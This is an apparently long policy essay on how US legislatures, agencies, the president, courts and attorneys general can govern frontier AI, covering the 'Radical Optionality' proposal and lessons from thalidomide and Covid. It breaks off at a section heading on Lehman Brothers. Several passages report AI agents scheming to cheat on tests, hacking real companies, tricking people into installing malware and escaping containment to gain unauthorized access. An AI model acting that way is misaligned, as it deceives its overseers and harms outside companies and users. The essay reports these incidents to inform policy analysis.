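# Governing advanced AI before a crisis: legislation, regulators and attorneys general

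## Who can act on advanced AI, and with what powers

The governance of advanced AI is the effort by public bodies to influence how companies train, test and release the most capable models. In the United States, where most leading developers are based, Congress, the state legislatures, the president, several federal agencies, state attorneys general and the courts share authority over them. Most of their powers come from laws older than the technology.

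*Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) gave an early definition of frontier models as highly capable general-purpose models that might be dangerous enough to severely threaten public safety. That definition is hard to apply in law because nobody knows how dangerous a model is before testing it. Legislators have mostly turned to training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The FRONTIER Act, a bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026, sets the threshold at 10²⁶ operations (a one followed by 26 zeros), counting later substantial modifications. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office defines a frontier developer as any company that has trained such a model or started to. A compute threshold is convenient because developers can calculate the number before training begins. But compute measures the effort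 that goes into training, so a more efficient method can produce an equally capable model below the threshold.

*Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) counts "roughly five" companies working at this level.

Three harms dominate the laws and proposals. The first is large cyberattacks. *Kicking the Tires* (Ball and Frazier, 2026) cites a British government test in which Mythos, a model from the developer Anthropic, could with some reliability carry out a 32-step attack on a corporate network, work that takes people 20 hours. The second is help with weapons. The Institute for Law & AI's 2024 memorandum, *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, warned that models might soon help terrorists or hostile states acquire biological, chemical or nuclear arms. In late 2026, this concern still rested on tests and forecasts. The third is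 loss of control over AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on computers with little supervision. This concern was based on real incidents. The New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026) cites reports of agents scheming to cheat on tests, hacking real companies and trying to trick people into installing malicious software.

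### Statutes, rules, orders, agreements and lawsuits

How fast a government can respond to any of this depends largely on the legal form it chooses.

A statute is a law that a legislature passes. It specifies what happens to a company that breaks it, which is usually a fine, sometimes an order to change its conduct, and occasionally prosecution. Federal statutes are slow to pass. Most bills need 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate, and overriding a presidential veto takes a two-thirds majority in both chambers. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) found in mid-September that none of the eleven bills had reached the House floor. The FRONTIER Act took seven weeks to get from discussion draft to formal introduction, the first step in the process, and *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* called that fast for Congress.

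Crises are the usual exception to congressional inaction. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) lists three large bipartisan laws, on infrastructure, semiconductors and guns, that Congress passed after the January 6, 2021 attack on the Capitol and the COVID pandemic. The earliest came ten months after the attack. On this evidence, a crisis may make Congress willing to act but not make it act quickly.

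An agency rule is a binding regulation that a government agency writes under a power granted by statute. The agency normally publishes a proposal, takes public comments, responds to them and issues a final version, which takes effect no sooner than 30 days later. This often takes a year or more, but agencies can sometimes skip steps. In October 2023, according to the Institute for Law & AI, the Commerce Department waived the 30-day wait for a rule on exports of AI chips to China, and the rule took effect within days. Anyone who breaks a rule faces the penalties in the statute that authorizes it, and a court can strike down a rule that goes further than that statute allows.

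An executive order is a written instruction from the president to the executive branch, and it can be issued quickly. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that the White House abruptly postponed an AI order in late May 2026 and that President Donald Trump signed a nearly identical text on June 2. The order, printed in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework through which developers could give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before wider release. Under one clause, the section cannot be read to authorize mandatory licensing. Because an order addresses agencies, a private company generally cannot violate it, and the company faces legal consequences only if an agency then uses a power that a statute already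 gave the agency. Orders are also easy to undo. In 2025, Trump rescinded President Joe Biden's 2023 order, which had required developers to report on AI model testing.

A voluntary agreement needs only willing signatories. In September 2026, five AI developers (Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI) and the chipmaker Nvidia accepted a four-point White House accord on internal controls and outside audits. Trump called it "morally binding", but Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, found no enforcement mechanism. The accord had no deadlines until December, when the companies agreed to form internal safety teams and hire external auditors by December 31, and to have minimum internal standards for technical controls by January 31, 2027. According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, the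 auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

Companies normally face no legal penalty for breaking such a promise, but a "voluntary" request from the government can still carry weight because a company will also consider the government's other powers. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI limited the release of its GPT-5.6 model at the administration's request, and launched it broadly only after officials approved in July. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, argues that OpenAI had noticed that the Commerce Department had just forced Anthropic's models offline. This is an inference about OpenAI's motive, though a plausible one.

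Someone who sues asks a court to apply existing law to particular conduct. Governments can sue, and so can private parties who can show an injury. OpenAI, for instance, faces a class action under California's computer-fraud law over its agents' break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A final judgment often takes years. A company that defies a court order is in contempt, and the judge can fine it until it complies.

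### What each institution can do without a new law

| Institution | Power | Trigger | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Congress | Hold hearings, compel testimony and documents, set terms for federal spending | A decision by the majority, often by a committee's chair | Weeks for a hearing; longer if a witness resists |
| State legislatures | Pass laws that bind developers doing business in the state | A majority vote and, normally, the governor's signature | Months, within the legislative calendar |
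| President | Direct agencies, set conditions on federal contracts, use emergency powers over foreign transactions | The president's decision; emergency powers need a declared emergency | Days for an order; one or two months for agencies to carry it out |
| Commerce Department | Require a license to export controlled technology, by rule or by letter to one company | A judgment that the export threatens national security | Hours by letter; months by ordinary rule |
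| CAISI, Commerce's AI testing body | Test models and share the findings | The developer's consent | Weeks |
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Demand information for industry studies; act against unfair or deceptive business practices | None for a study; a suspected violation for a case | Months for a study; years for a contested case |
| State attorneys general | Investigate, demand documents and sue on the public's behalf | A suspected breach of state law or harm to residents | Weeks to open an inquiry; years to a judgment |
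| Courts | Award damages, issue injunctions, strike down unlawful government action | A lawsuit by someone entitled to bring it | Days for a temporary order; years for a final ruling |

In Congress, the power to compel answers from AI companies depends largely on which party holds the majority. In October 2026, Democrats on several House committees asked OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google and SpaceX to describe their security practices and report cases in which their AI tools had acted in unintended ways. The Democrats were in the minority, so they could not require the companies to answer. Bracy (2026) points out in *Democratic midterm wins set stage for tougher tech and AI scrutiny* that control of the committees brings the power to issue subpoenas, which are legal demands that a witness cannot simply ignore.

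The president has less power over advanced AI than it may appear. The Institute for Law & AI surveyed existing federal powers and concluded that they could not support a complete system for tracking and licensing frontier models. The most discussed is the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute that lets the president put defense orders ahead of other business, subsidize production and collect information from industry. Ball and Frazier see no clear basis in the act for forcing a developer to submit a model for vetting. The institute takes a more favorable view of the act in its memorandum, and calls some published objections to Biden's reporting requirement legally dubious. The two positions are compatible, since reporting test results is a smaller demand than handing over a model.

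Officials have also tried to use the Defense Production Act for purposes other than safety. In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to invoke it to make Anthropic supply its technology on the Pentagon's terms, when the company was refusing to allow uses in autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, found that the statute's ambiguities could help either side. A president is on safer legal ground setting conditions in federal contracts, because courts require only a reasonably close link between the condition and economical, efficient government purchasing. In practice, though, a developer can avoid the condition by giving up its federal business.

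The Commerce Department has the fastest tool. Its export office can send an "is informed" letter, which immediately imposes a license requirement on a named company, with no public comment period. On June 12, 2026, Anthropic received an order to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models. It could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it withdrew both models from everyone (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). The government published neither the order nor its legal basis. Just Security thought the most likely basis was the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. An article at War on the Rocks presents the episode as an example of a wider problem, in which the government falls back on blunt tools and private pressure because it lacks proportionate remedies and a standard way to evaluate models.

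The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the same department, has technical expertise but no power to compel companies to cooperate. In May 2026 it reached agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to examine models before release, according to RTTNews' *U.S. Government Steps Up AI Oversight With New Testing Agreements* (2026). The Institute for Security and Technology argues that even if Congress made such tests compulsory, the requirement would be effective only to the extent that CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up with every release.

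The FTC and state attorneys general enforce general consumer law, so they can act against AI companies without an AI-specific statute. The FTC can treat a practice as unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits, so the agency need not wait for the injury to occur. Still, commentators cited by the Institute for Law & AI consider this power awkward for addressing dangers such as weapons development, which are far from the agency's usual work. Attorneys general answer to their states, and most are elected, so they can act when the federal government prefers not to, as California's did when it sued OpenAI in November 2026.

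### Preemption and injunctions

Any of these actors can be blocked by another. Federal law, for example, can displace state law, which is called preemption. The Constitution makes federal law supreme, so Congress can pass a statute that expressly bars states from regulating a given subject. Courts can also find preemption without an express clause, most simply when a company cannot obey both laws at once. *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, from the Future of Privacy Forum, describes an express clause in the Great American AI Act, a federal draft of June 2026. The clause would have barred, for three years, state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. A president cannot normally displace a state law by executive order, because that takes a valid federal statute or an agency rule made under one.

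An injunction is a court order to do something or to stop doing it. Because trials are slow, a judge can grant a preliminary injunction that lasts until the case ends. The judge mainly considers whether the party seeking it is likely to win and whether waiting would cause harm that money could not repair, but also weighs the hardship to the other side and the public interest. A state can seek an injunction against a developer, and a developer can seek one against a government by arguing that an agency has exceeded its powers or that a rule violates the Constitution. Controls on software are open to such challenges. In the 1990s, courts struck down export regulations that prohibited the publication of encryption programs, treating them as unconstitutional restraints on speech.

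### The position in early December 2026

California, New York and Illinois had enacted disclosure laws for frontier developers. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on published safety frameworks, despite federal opposition to state rules. Congress had passed no frontier AI statute but had three major proposals before it, one of them still a discussion draft. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. Democrats had won both chambers in the November elections and were due to take control in January 2027, but Trump was still president, so government would be divided (NPR, *Democrats win the Senate*, 2026). Trump had repeatedly dismissed calls for mandatory rules, so any bill was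 unlikely to become law. One way around a veto was to attach AI provisions to the routine bills that Congress must pass every year, according to AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026).

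## The argument for preparing early

Statutes and agency rules take a long time to make, so a government that wants them has to start before it knows exactly what it will need. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge described this kind of difficulty as a "dilemma of control". While a technology is new, people can change it easily but do not know what harm it will do. By the time they know, other technologies and businesses depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive. His example, as Croy (1996) recounts in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, was the car. Designers could easily have altered it in 1908, but nobody could have foreseen the air pollution, and by the time the damage was obvious, the car was hard to change.

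Collingridge had little faith in better forecasting. He advised people to keep their options open and make decisions that they could correct quickly and cheaply, though he admitted that this flexibility is usually expensive. Croy, a philosopher, thought this admission weakened the argument. He reasoned that someone who could not foresee air pollution in 1908 could not have estimated the cost of monitoring it either, and so could not have known how much to spend on flexibility. In his view, flexibility is worth the expense only if people can predict, at least roughly, that their mistakes will be serious.

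A related difficulty is the "pacing problem", in which technology often changes faster than legislatures, agencies and courts can adapt. Winter and Bullock (2026) give an example in *Radical Optionality*, an essay on governing AI under uncertainty. California's SB 1047, a safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model built on a base model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. If the bill had become law, legislators would have had to pass another one to correct the threshold.

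These problems need different remedies, because a legislature that could act quickly would still need to know what to write, and regulators who foresaw a harm would still have to follow slow procedures. Winter and Bullock think AI makes both problems worse, because developers do not always know what their own models can do and people tend to underestimate exponential growth. They give the example of the International Energy Agency, which predicted for more than a decade that the growth of solar power would level off or decline, while the industry kept growing at roughly 25% a year.

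### The premises of *Radical Optionality*

Christoph Winter directs the Institute for Law & AI, or LawAI, where Charlie Bullock is a senior research fellow. They propose avoiding overregulation for now while quickly building "the institutions, information channels and legal authorities" that governments would need to respond well later. Their published essay rests on four assumptions. A preview version listed a fifth, that the benefits of transformative AI will probably outweigh its risks, and the final text still relies on a similar assumption.

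They start from a real possibility that transformative AI will arrive within ten years. They define transformative AI as AI that brings about a transition at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. They do not defend the assumption, and Bullock (2026), restating the case in AI Frontiers in July, declined to argue with anyone certain that such systems will not arrive in our lifetimes. But the argument depends only on this being possible, and some prominent opponents of regulation think very advanced AI is likely. Dean Ball, who was the main staff writer of the White House's 2025 AI Action Plan and is skeptical of most proposed AI rules, told 80,000 Hours that the chance of superintelligence within 20 years was upwards of 80%, maybe 90%.

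The claim about benefits has weaker support. Winter and Bullock concede that nobody can settle it scientifically, and rely on the rule of thumb that new technologies have usually, though not always, been good for society in the long term. But they define transformative AI by comparison with the agricultural and industrial revolutions, and two cases are little evidence of how such changes turn out. Ball is persuaded by disputed evidence that people were less healthy for a very long time after they took up farming than they had been as hunter-gatherers. The case for building capacity does not depend on AI being beneficial, since a person who expects it to do more harm than good has at least as much reason to want a competent regulator. The premise does matter for the other half of the strategy, holding back from restrictions in the meantime.

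Few people dispute that governments are uncertain about how to regulate AI. Winter and Bullock infer from the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992 that governments should learn more before they write detailed rules. In that act, Congress tried to anticipate the future of home taping, but the personal computer made the law mostly obsolete almost at once. Uncertainty does not automatically justify waiting, however, because a government unsure which rules it needs also cannot tell how long it can safely go without them.

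They next argue that a powerful technology with both civilian and military uses will inevitably require some government oversight. They point to nuclear weapons, which hardly anyone would leave to the market. Recent events support the prediction. Liu (2026) observes that an administration that had promised to cut back AI oversight went on to establish the first federal review framework for frontier models. This does not show that governments should intervene, but Winter and Bullock respond that an unprepared government is likely to do so clumsily or too harshly, so even people who dislike regulation have reason to want it done well.

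Finally, they assume that the capacity to act competently takes years to build. Germany committed itself to supporting the development of AI safety institutes in 2024, and according to LawAI (2026) its National Security Council formally decided to set one up on June 8, 2026, so the decision alone took about two years. Governments can act much faster than this, as the June 2026 export order showed, but acting competently requires people who understand the models.

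### What they would have governments do

From these premises Winter and Bullock derive a program of measures that they consider useful whether or not transformative AI arrives soon:

- Companies would publish some information about their models and report more sensitive details confidentially to a government agency. Auditors would later check whether a company's safety plans were adequate and whether it was following them.
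- Employees could warn a designated agency about serious dangers without fear of retaliation, even if their employer had broken no law.
- Agencies, and the governments of close allies, would set up secure ways to exchange information about models.
- Legislators would let an agency define which models a law covers, so that it could update the definition without a new statute. Some rules would take effect only when a specified event occurred.
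- Governments would test models themselves and help to pay for independent testers.
- The federal government would write voluntary security standards to stop thieves from copying model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. It could require its contractors to meet them.
- Governments would hire more experts than they currently need, and might keep a reserve of private-sector specialists to call on in an emergency.
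- Congress would not displace state AI laws until it had decided what should replace them.

Winter and Bullock want governments to spend an extraordinary amount of money, effort and political capital on preparing early. They say this would impose "only negligible burdens" on AI companies, with taxpayers bearing most of the cost. Their best evidence on burdens is a reporting rule that the Commerce Department proposed under President Biden and later abandoned. They estimate that it would have required about five companies to each send the department one email every few months. None of those companies objected to the basic idea during the public comment period, although OpenAI and Anthropic asked for changes.

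The estimate is fair for companies that already run the tests they would have to report, but it leaves out the cost of the tests. The paper also acknowledges that audits are more burdensome than reports, that badly designed disclosure could expose trade secrets, and that whistleblower laws invite some frivolous lawsuits. These costs are small for companies with billions of dollars in revenue. It is reasonable to call the cost of reporting and hiring "negligible", but less certain that the word fits audits, whose cost depends on rules that nobody has written yet.

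### An illustrative calculation

Suppose, using invented figures, that groundwork costs $1 billion over five years, that there is a 5% chance the government will need it, and that a faster response would then save $100 billion. The expected saving is $5 billion, which is $4 billion more than the cost. The groundwork would break even at a 1% chance, since 1% of $100 billion is $1 billion. So even someone who puts the chance of a crisis at 2% should be willing to pay for it.

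The $100 billion has to be the additional saving from groundwork, because an unprepared government would still do something. If emergency hiring and borrowed experts could secure half of that saving without groundwork, groundwork would add only $50 billion and the break-even probability would rise to 2%. Groundwork can also fail, for instance because the agency hired the wrong specialists or its leaders ignored them. With the original figures, it has to work at least one time in five to pay for itself.

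A more serious omission is the harm that the groundwork itself could do. Officials might use a new power too soon, or turn it against a company they dislike. If such an episode would cost $40 billion, a 10% chance of it cancels the $4 billion gain. The comparison with financial options is misleading here. A financial option gives its holder the right to buy or sell something later at a fixed price, and once bought it is never worth less than zero, because the holder can let it expire. A government's option can be worth less than zero, because officials decide whether to use it and other people bear most of the harm if they decide badly.

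Winter and Bullock's version of the calculation has the same gap. They write that even if a measure had a 95% chance of being wasted, a 5% chance of some positive impact would justify its cost a thousand times over. For that to be true of a $1 billion program, the positive impact would have to be worth $20 trillion. They limit the argument to measures that seem likely to do more good than harm, but their critics dispute whether a given power meets that condition. Croy's complaint about Collingridge also applies, since nobody can measure the 5% or the $100 billion in advance. Still, for spending on staff and testing, where the danger of misuse is low, a program would be worth its cost even if the estimates were several times too high.

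### Leaving it to the market

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, is the best-known defender of "permissionless innovation". R Street's *The high price of regulating AI* summarizes his position as letting experiments proceed unless a technology poses a concrete, near-term threat, and using targeted laws to deal with specific abuses. Truth on the Market's *Too Much Order, Too Soon* makes a related argument, that the limits Anthropic put on a model before releasing it are a sign that market discipline is already shaping the industry.

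Winter and Bullock accept that market incentives do much to govern how AI companies behave, but reply that companies put their shareholders first and that an industry group cannot force a reckless member to follow its standards when billions of dollars are at stake. They add that the two main proposals for private regulation, one by Ball and the other by Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, depend on a capable government office to license and supervise the private regulators.

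The events of June 2026 weakened the market position further. The newsletter Out of Control had opposed an "FDA for AI", a regulator that would approve models before release as the Food and Drug Administration approves drugs. After the export order, the newsletter described unexplained intervention as potentially far worse, and its *What's Worse Than an "FDA for AI"?* asked Congress for a statute with clear standards and transparent procedures. Thierer had already urged Congress to act promptly on a national framework in his 2025 testimony to a House subcommittee, though he wanted the framework to stop what he called the Europeanization of American technology policy. Free-market critics can still reasonably argue about how much a regulator should be able to do, but it is harder for them to argue that the government should have no expertise when it intervenes anyway.

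### Binding limits now

Other critics think preparation is far too little. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, wants developers to be required to show that their systems are safe enough, as makers of medicines and aircraft are. He predicts in Computer Weekly's *AI safety cannot wait for a ‘Chernobyl moment’, experts warn* that the public would demand a complete shutdown after a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl. For consumer products, *Against AI Half Measures* sets out duties of loyalty and care, design rules and prohibitions.

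People in this camp can also object that preparation suits the industry, a concern that Bullock discussed on the Future of Life Institute podcast *How to Govern AI When You Can't Predict the Future*. The concern has some merit. In *Import AI 456*, Jack Clark of Anthropic endorsed all the recommendations. OpenAI has proposed a larger role for the government's testing center, and some leading companies have asked for mandatory audits. Companies may support these policies because they are sensible, or because they are cheap and delay something more expensive.

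Winter and Bullock make three replies. The first is that strict limits might slow democracies while authoritarian states carry on. The second is that sweeping measures, such as a treaty banning frontier development, have no realistic chance of becoming law soon. The third is that anyone who wants such measures can support groundwork now and keep campaigning. In *Scaling Laws, Radical Optionality*, a discussion of the essay, Rozenshtein, Winter and Bullock (2026) also consider the danger that Europe's precautionary approach produces rules that regulators lack the expertise to enforce. The point about expertise is the most persuasive, because a ban on unsafe models achieves little if nobody in government can tell which models are unsafe. The point about political realism applies only to the most sweeping measures, not to narrower limits such as a power to stop one particular model.

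The remaining objection is that, without a trigger for restrictions, a government can go on preparing indefinitely. People who want limits are being asked to wait, in exchange for an implied promise that the government will regulate once the need is clear. LawAI has acknowledged this difficulty. *AI Will Automate Compliance*, a post on LawAI's site by two writers who disagree about how much to regulate, proposes making the promise credible by passing a rule now that takes effect only once AI can check compliance cheaply. In its example, the trigger is a system that wrongly flags or wrongly clears a model no more than 1% of the time, at no more than $10,000 per check. The post concedes that a Commerce secretary hostile to regulation could put off declaring that such a system exists. *Radical Optionality* recommends conditional rules in general but does not specify when preparation should give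 way to restrictions, and governments have not filled the gap. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control incident should set off an emergency response.

### Bad rules that last

Ball worries most that an early rule will stay in force after the reasons for it no longer apply. "Regulation invites path dependency," he told 80,000 Hours, and he thinks policymakers are still far from understanding the nature of the problem. In an interview that Wiblin published in December 2025, he also said that democratic government is "meant to be reactive", with the government responding to the public's impulses.

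Winter and Bullock largely agree with him on this point, which is why they would postpone detailed rules. But institutions and definitions can become entrenched too. They criticize the EU AI Act for fixing in statute that its obligations apply to models, which has left it unclear when a modified model counts as a new one. They would let agencies update definitions, though they acknowledge that agencies are less accountable to voters than legislatures are and that the Supreme Court has been limiting how much power Congress can delegate to them.

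A decision against regulation can also be hard to undo. In 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year freeze on state AI laws from a budget bill. Winter and Bullock point out that Congress enacted only 27 laws in 2023, so it would have been unlikely to reverse the freeze or replace it with federal rules. Fear of lock-in is a good reason to give new requirements an expiry date or a scheduled review, but not much of a reason to oppose hiring or information-gathering, which commit a government to very little.

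### Powers that officials might misuse

Recent events have lent the most support to the objection that the government itself might abuse the capacity it builds. Bullock describes the libertarian version as the worry that giving the government this capacity is like handing someone a hammer on the promise that they will not start imagining nails, and he says he cannot guarantee against abuse. Because of this danger, he and Winter leave any major expansion of emergency powers out of their program. They describe what remains as common-sense ways to build capacity that do not lend themselves to abuse, and they would rely on elected officials to supervise the agencies. They also suggest that officials should be allowed to use only AI systems designed to refuse illegal orders.

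Clark supports the whole program but notes that a sufficiently motivated government can turn a mild authority into something much more forceful than its drafters intended. Leicht, in *Locked Down*, describes how this could happen with voluntary review. Once the National Security Agency sees models before anyone else, officials will realize that they could intervene, and they can delay a release just by taking longer over the tests. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the administration's unpublished framework for such reviews "voluntary" in name only. Rinehart (2026), in *The Mythos Moment and the Reordering of AI Governance*, says companies' freedom to release models increasingly depends on standards that officials write in secret.

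Testing undermines the claim that information-gathering is harmless, because it gives officials a reason and an occasion to act even when the law gives them no power to block anything. Supervision by elected officials is only a partial safeguard, because the White House, one of the supervisors Winter and Bullock have in mind, is also one of the most likely sources of abuse. Independent agencies offer less protection than they used to. A reader commenting on Bullock's article noted that the Supreme Court ruled on June 29, 2026, that the president can remove members of the Federal Trade Commission at will.

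Even so, the critics' evidence does not favor doing nothing. Commerce used an export power it already had, and Congress had passed no frontier AI law to constrain it. Leicht, who fears government control of AI more than most, concludes that Congress should pass a modest law soon, because legislatures that acted late or reactively have often given the executive more power. He would also keep expertise in civilian agencies and with independent evaluators, so that intelligence agencies cannot claim to be the only ones who understand the models. The objection is mainly about how a legislature designs the groundwork. Published standards, deadlines for reviews and a right of appeal would answer much of it, but Winter and Bullock say little about any of them.

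### Whether it is still early

Radical optionality was the subject of a talk at Harvard Law School in April 2025, before the incidents of 2026. By August 24, 2026, when LawAI co-hosted an event on AI agents, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Britain's AI Security Institute had all disclosed serious failures to contain such agents. *AI Models Are Escaping Their Cages*, a piece from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, includes three cases in which Anthropic's models gained unauthorized access to outside companies. Mackenzie Arnold, who runs LawAI's work on US policy, said at the event that the issues had gone "from theoretical to urgent in a matter of weeks". LawAI reported that Arnold called for mandatory incident reporting, powers to investigate and well-defined ways for the government to respond, all "in place before the next major incident".

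AI agents had already carried out cyberattacks, so governments were preparing for a repeat and could no longer act "before it is urgent". An article in Just Security treated the incidents as warning shots, limited enough that people could recover and learn from them without much harm. That is about the best outcome Collingridge's dilemma allows, because the harm becomes visible while it is still small. The evidence on biological weapons still came from tests and forecasts, so governments had more time to prepare for them, though nobody knew how much.

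The other half of the dilemma, that waiting makes it harder to change course, was getting worse. Leicht describes a growing mutual dependence, in which the government needs the leading developers for strategic advantage and a rising stock market, and the developers accept more government control to stay in the race. Each year of this dependence adds to the difficulty. Winter and Bullock themselves expect that preparation will at some point stop being enough. They write that if transformative AI is imminent and grave dangers are appearing, substantive regulation could be both necessary and politically inevitable. They give no test for recognizing that point, and people who had read the same incident reports disagreed about whether it had come.

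Two changes to the illustrative calculation can offset each other. Suppose the incidents raise the chance that the government will need its groundwork from 5% to 50%, but starting late means the groundwork can secure only a tenth of the $100 billion. The expected saving is still $5 billion, so the $1 billion is as well spent as before, but there is much less reason to spread it over five years.

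## What earlier crises show about preparation

The case for early groundwork depends partly on a theory of how governments change policy. The political scientist John Kingdon argued that major changes happen in brief, unpredictable windows, when public attention to a problem coincides with a workable proposal and favorable politics. Some advocates of AI regulation have adopted this theory. gabsherm, in *The Pre-Positioning Problem*, claims that the content of crisis legislation comes almost entirely from existing proposals. At a Hoover Institution (2024) conference on AI, the historian Philip Zelikow, who led the staff of the 9/11 Commission, said of managing catastrophic risk that "doing it before is better".

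Four American crises provide some evidence on whether this is true. They also help distinguish two kinds of groundwork, proposals ready for Congress to pass and powers officials can already use.

### Thalidomide and the drug law of 1962

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gained the power to review new drugs for safety because of a disaster in 1937. That October, a company began selling a liquid medicine made with a chemical relative of antifreeze. It had tested the product for taste and color but not for safety, which the law did not require. The medicine killed 107 people, according to the historian Dominique Tobbell's *Allied Against Reform*. Bills to strengthen the drug laws had been stuck in Congress, and one passed the following year.

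In December 1959, Senator Estes Kefauver opened hearings on the drug industry. He was mainly interested in high prices, but witnesses raised other problems, and a former drug company executive said that some products did not work. Kefauver introduced a bill in 1961. Drug companies, the American Medical Association and some members of his own party opposed it, and Tobbell describes the bill as "all but dead" before the thalidomide story reached the United States.

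Companies sold the sedative thalidomide in more than 40 countries, and many women took it for morning sickness. The historian John Swann describes its American history in the FDA's *50th Anniversary of the Kefauver-Harris Drug Amendments of 1962*. The application to sell thalidomide in the United States reached the FDA in September 1960 and went to a new medical officer, Frances Kelsey. Under the 1938 law, an application took effect automatically if the agency did nothing for 60 days. Kelsey thought the evidence was closer to testimonials than to clinical research, so she returned the application as incomplete. She kept asking for more data while the company complained to her superiors, who supported her.

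Late in 1961, doctors in Germany and Australia linked thalidomide to severe birth defects. The drug caused 8,000 to 10,000 cases worldwide. The United States had about 17, roughly ten of them because a drug company had supplied thalidomide to more than 1,000 doctors, supposedly for a clinical investigation.

American newspapers paid little attention until July 1962, when Kefauver's staff leaked Kelsey's story to the Washington Post. President Kennedy signed the final bill on October 10, according to the FDA. Congress had spent almost three years in hearings and stalemate before the leak, but the new law followed it in about three months.

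Asterisk's *Reputation (FDA's Version)* summarizes the political scientist Daniel Carpenter's account of the drug laws. He argues that the FDA and its allies in Congress had already prepared reforms and then shaped how the public understood each crisis, so catastrophe alone did not produce the laws. The leak supports his account, because people who already had a bill decided when the public would hear about the danger.

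But the bill lost most of Kefauver's measures to increase price competition before it passed, according to *Orphans in the Market*. Tobbell finds that the industry's prices and profits stayed high. The final law required companies to prove that their drugs worked and gave the FDA more control over clinical trials. The trial rules addressed the careless distribution of thalidomide, which had little to do with whether the drug worked. Drug researchers quoted in the Cato Institute's *Two Thalidomide Disasters* argue that even the new law would not have kept thalidomide off the American market.

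The bill therefore helped Congress act quickly, but it did not protect anyone from thalidomide. Americans' protection came mostly from the 1938 law and a reviewer who knew enough to use it. Congress was less willing to pay for such staff. Kennedy announced a 25% increase in the FDA's staff at the height of the scandal, but Congress removed the money for it a few months later, as a Merck executive quoted by Tobbell complained.

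### Emergency authorization and Covid-19

In the second case, Congress created a power long before officials needed it on a large scale. After the September 2001 attacks and the anthrax letters that followed, legislators worried that the FDA's normal approval process would be too slow during a biological attack. The Project BioShield Act of 2004 allowed the agency to authorize an unapproved product in a declared emergency. To do so, the FDA must reasonably believe that the product may be effective and that its known and potential benefits outweigh its risks, and there must be no adequate approved alternative.

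Congress wrote the emergency use authorization law mainly with terrorism in mind, but the wording also covered natural outbreaks. FDLI's *FDA Emergency Use Authorization* (2021) reports that the FDA used the law sparingly in its first 16 years, with 22 of the authorizations coming during the 2009 flu pandemic. Parasidis, Berman and Zettler (2021) count more than 400 authorizations for Covid-19 between February 4, 2020, and March 8, 2021.

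The FDA used its legal power to authorize a Covid test almost immediately, but the response still failed. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) submitted its complete application on February 3, 2020, and the FDA authorized the test the next day. The HHS Office of Inspector General, the health department's internal watchdog, describes what went wrong in *FDA Repeatedly Adapted Emergency Use Authorization Policies* (2022). The CDC sent the test to 115 laboratories, and 26 public health laboratories had reported trouble with one component by February 12. Contamination during manufacturing had spoiled that component.

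The FDA normally dealt with test developers, not the laboratories using their tests, so it assumed that dozens of public laboratories were testing patients. It learned from the news media that far fewer were, and on February 21 the CDC told it that the number was seven. The FDA did not authorize a second test until February 29, 25 days after the first.

The authorization system also held back some laboratories that had developed their own tests. They needed the FDA's permission to use the tests, and many did not know they could apply for it. On February 29 the agency let qualified laboratories start testing before it reviewed their applications, and by the third week of March manufacturers had released more than 10 million of the CDC's tests. Looser rules for antibody tests caused other problems. From March 16, companies could sell these tests without authorization, as long as they checked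 the tests themselves and notified the agency. By the end of April they had put 164 on the market, some of them unreliable, and in May the FDA began requiring manufacturers to apply for authorization.

The HHS Office of Inspector General's *FDA's Work With the Tri-Agency Task Force for Emergency Diagnostics* concerns a group that federal agencies had already set up in February 2019 for testing in this kind of emergency. But the agencies lacked a second source of tests and a reliable way to find out whether the first one was working.

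The same power did much better with vaccines. The FDA authorized the first one on December 11, 2020, and fully approved it in August 2021. That gap of about eight months is probably an overestimate of the time the emergency power saved, since the agency might have granted full approval sooner if it had had no alternative. Much of the speed also had other causes. Asterisk's reviewer, a former FDA employee, gives some of the credit to the agency's early guidance, which told companies what evidence they would need while they could still plan their trials around it.

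Officials also used the power badly. In 2020 the FDA authorized two malaria drugs, chloroquine and hydroxychloroquine, for Covid patients, days after President Trump publicly endorsed them. It revoked the authorization months later. According to FDLI, Trump had pressed the agency to act, and the low standard of evidence that allowed fast authorizations probably made it harder for officials to refuse.

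### Lehman Brothers and the missing wind-down power

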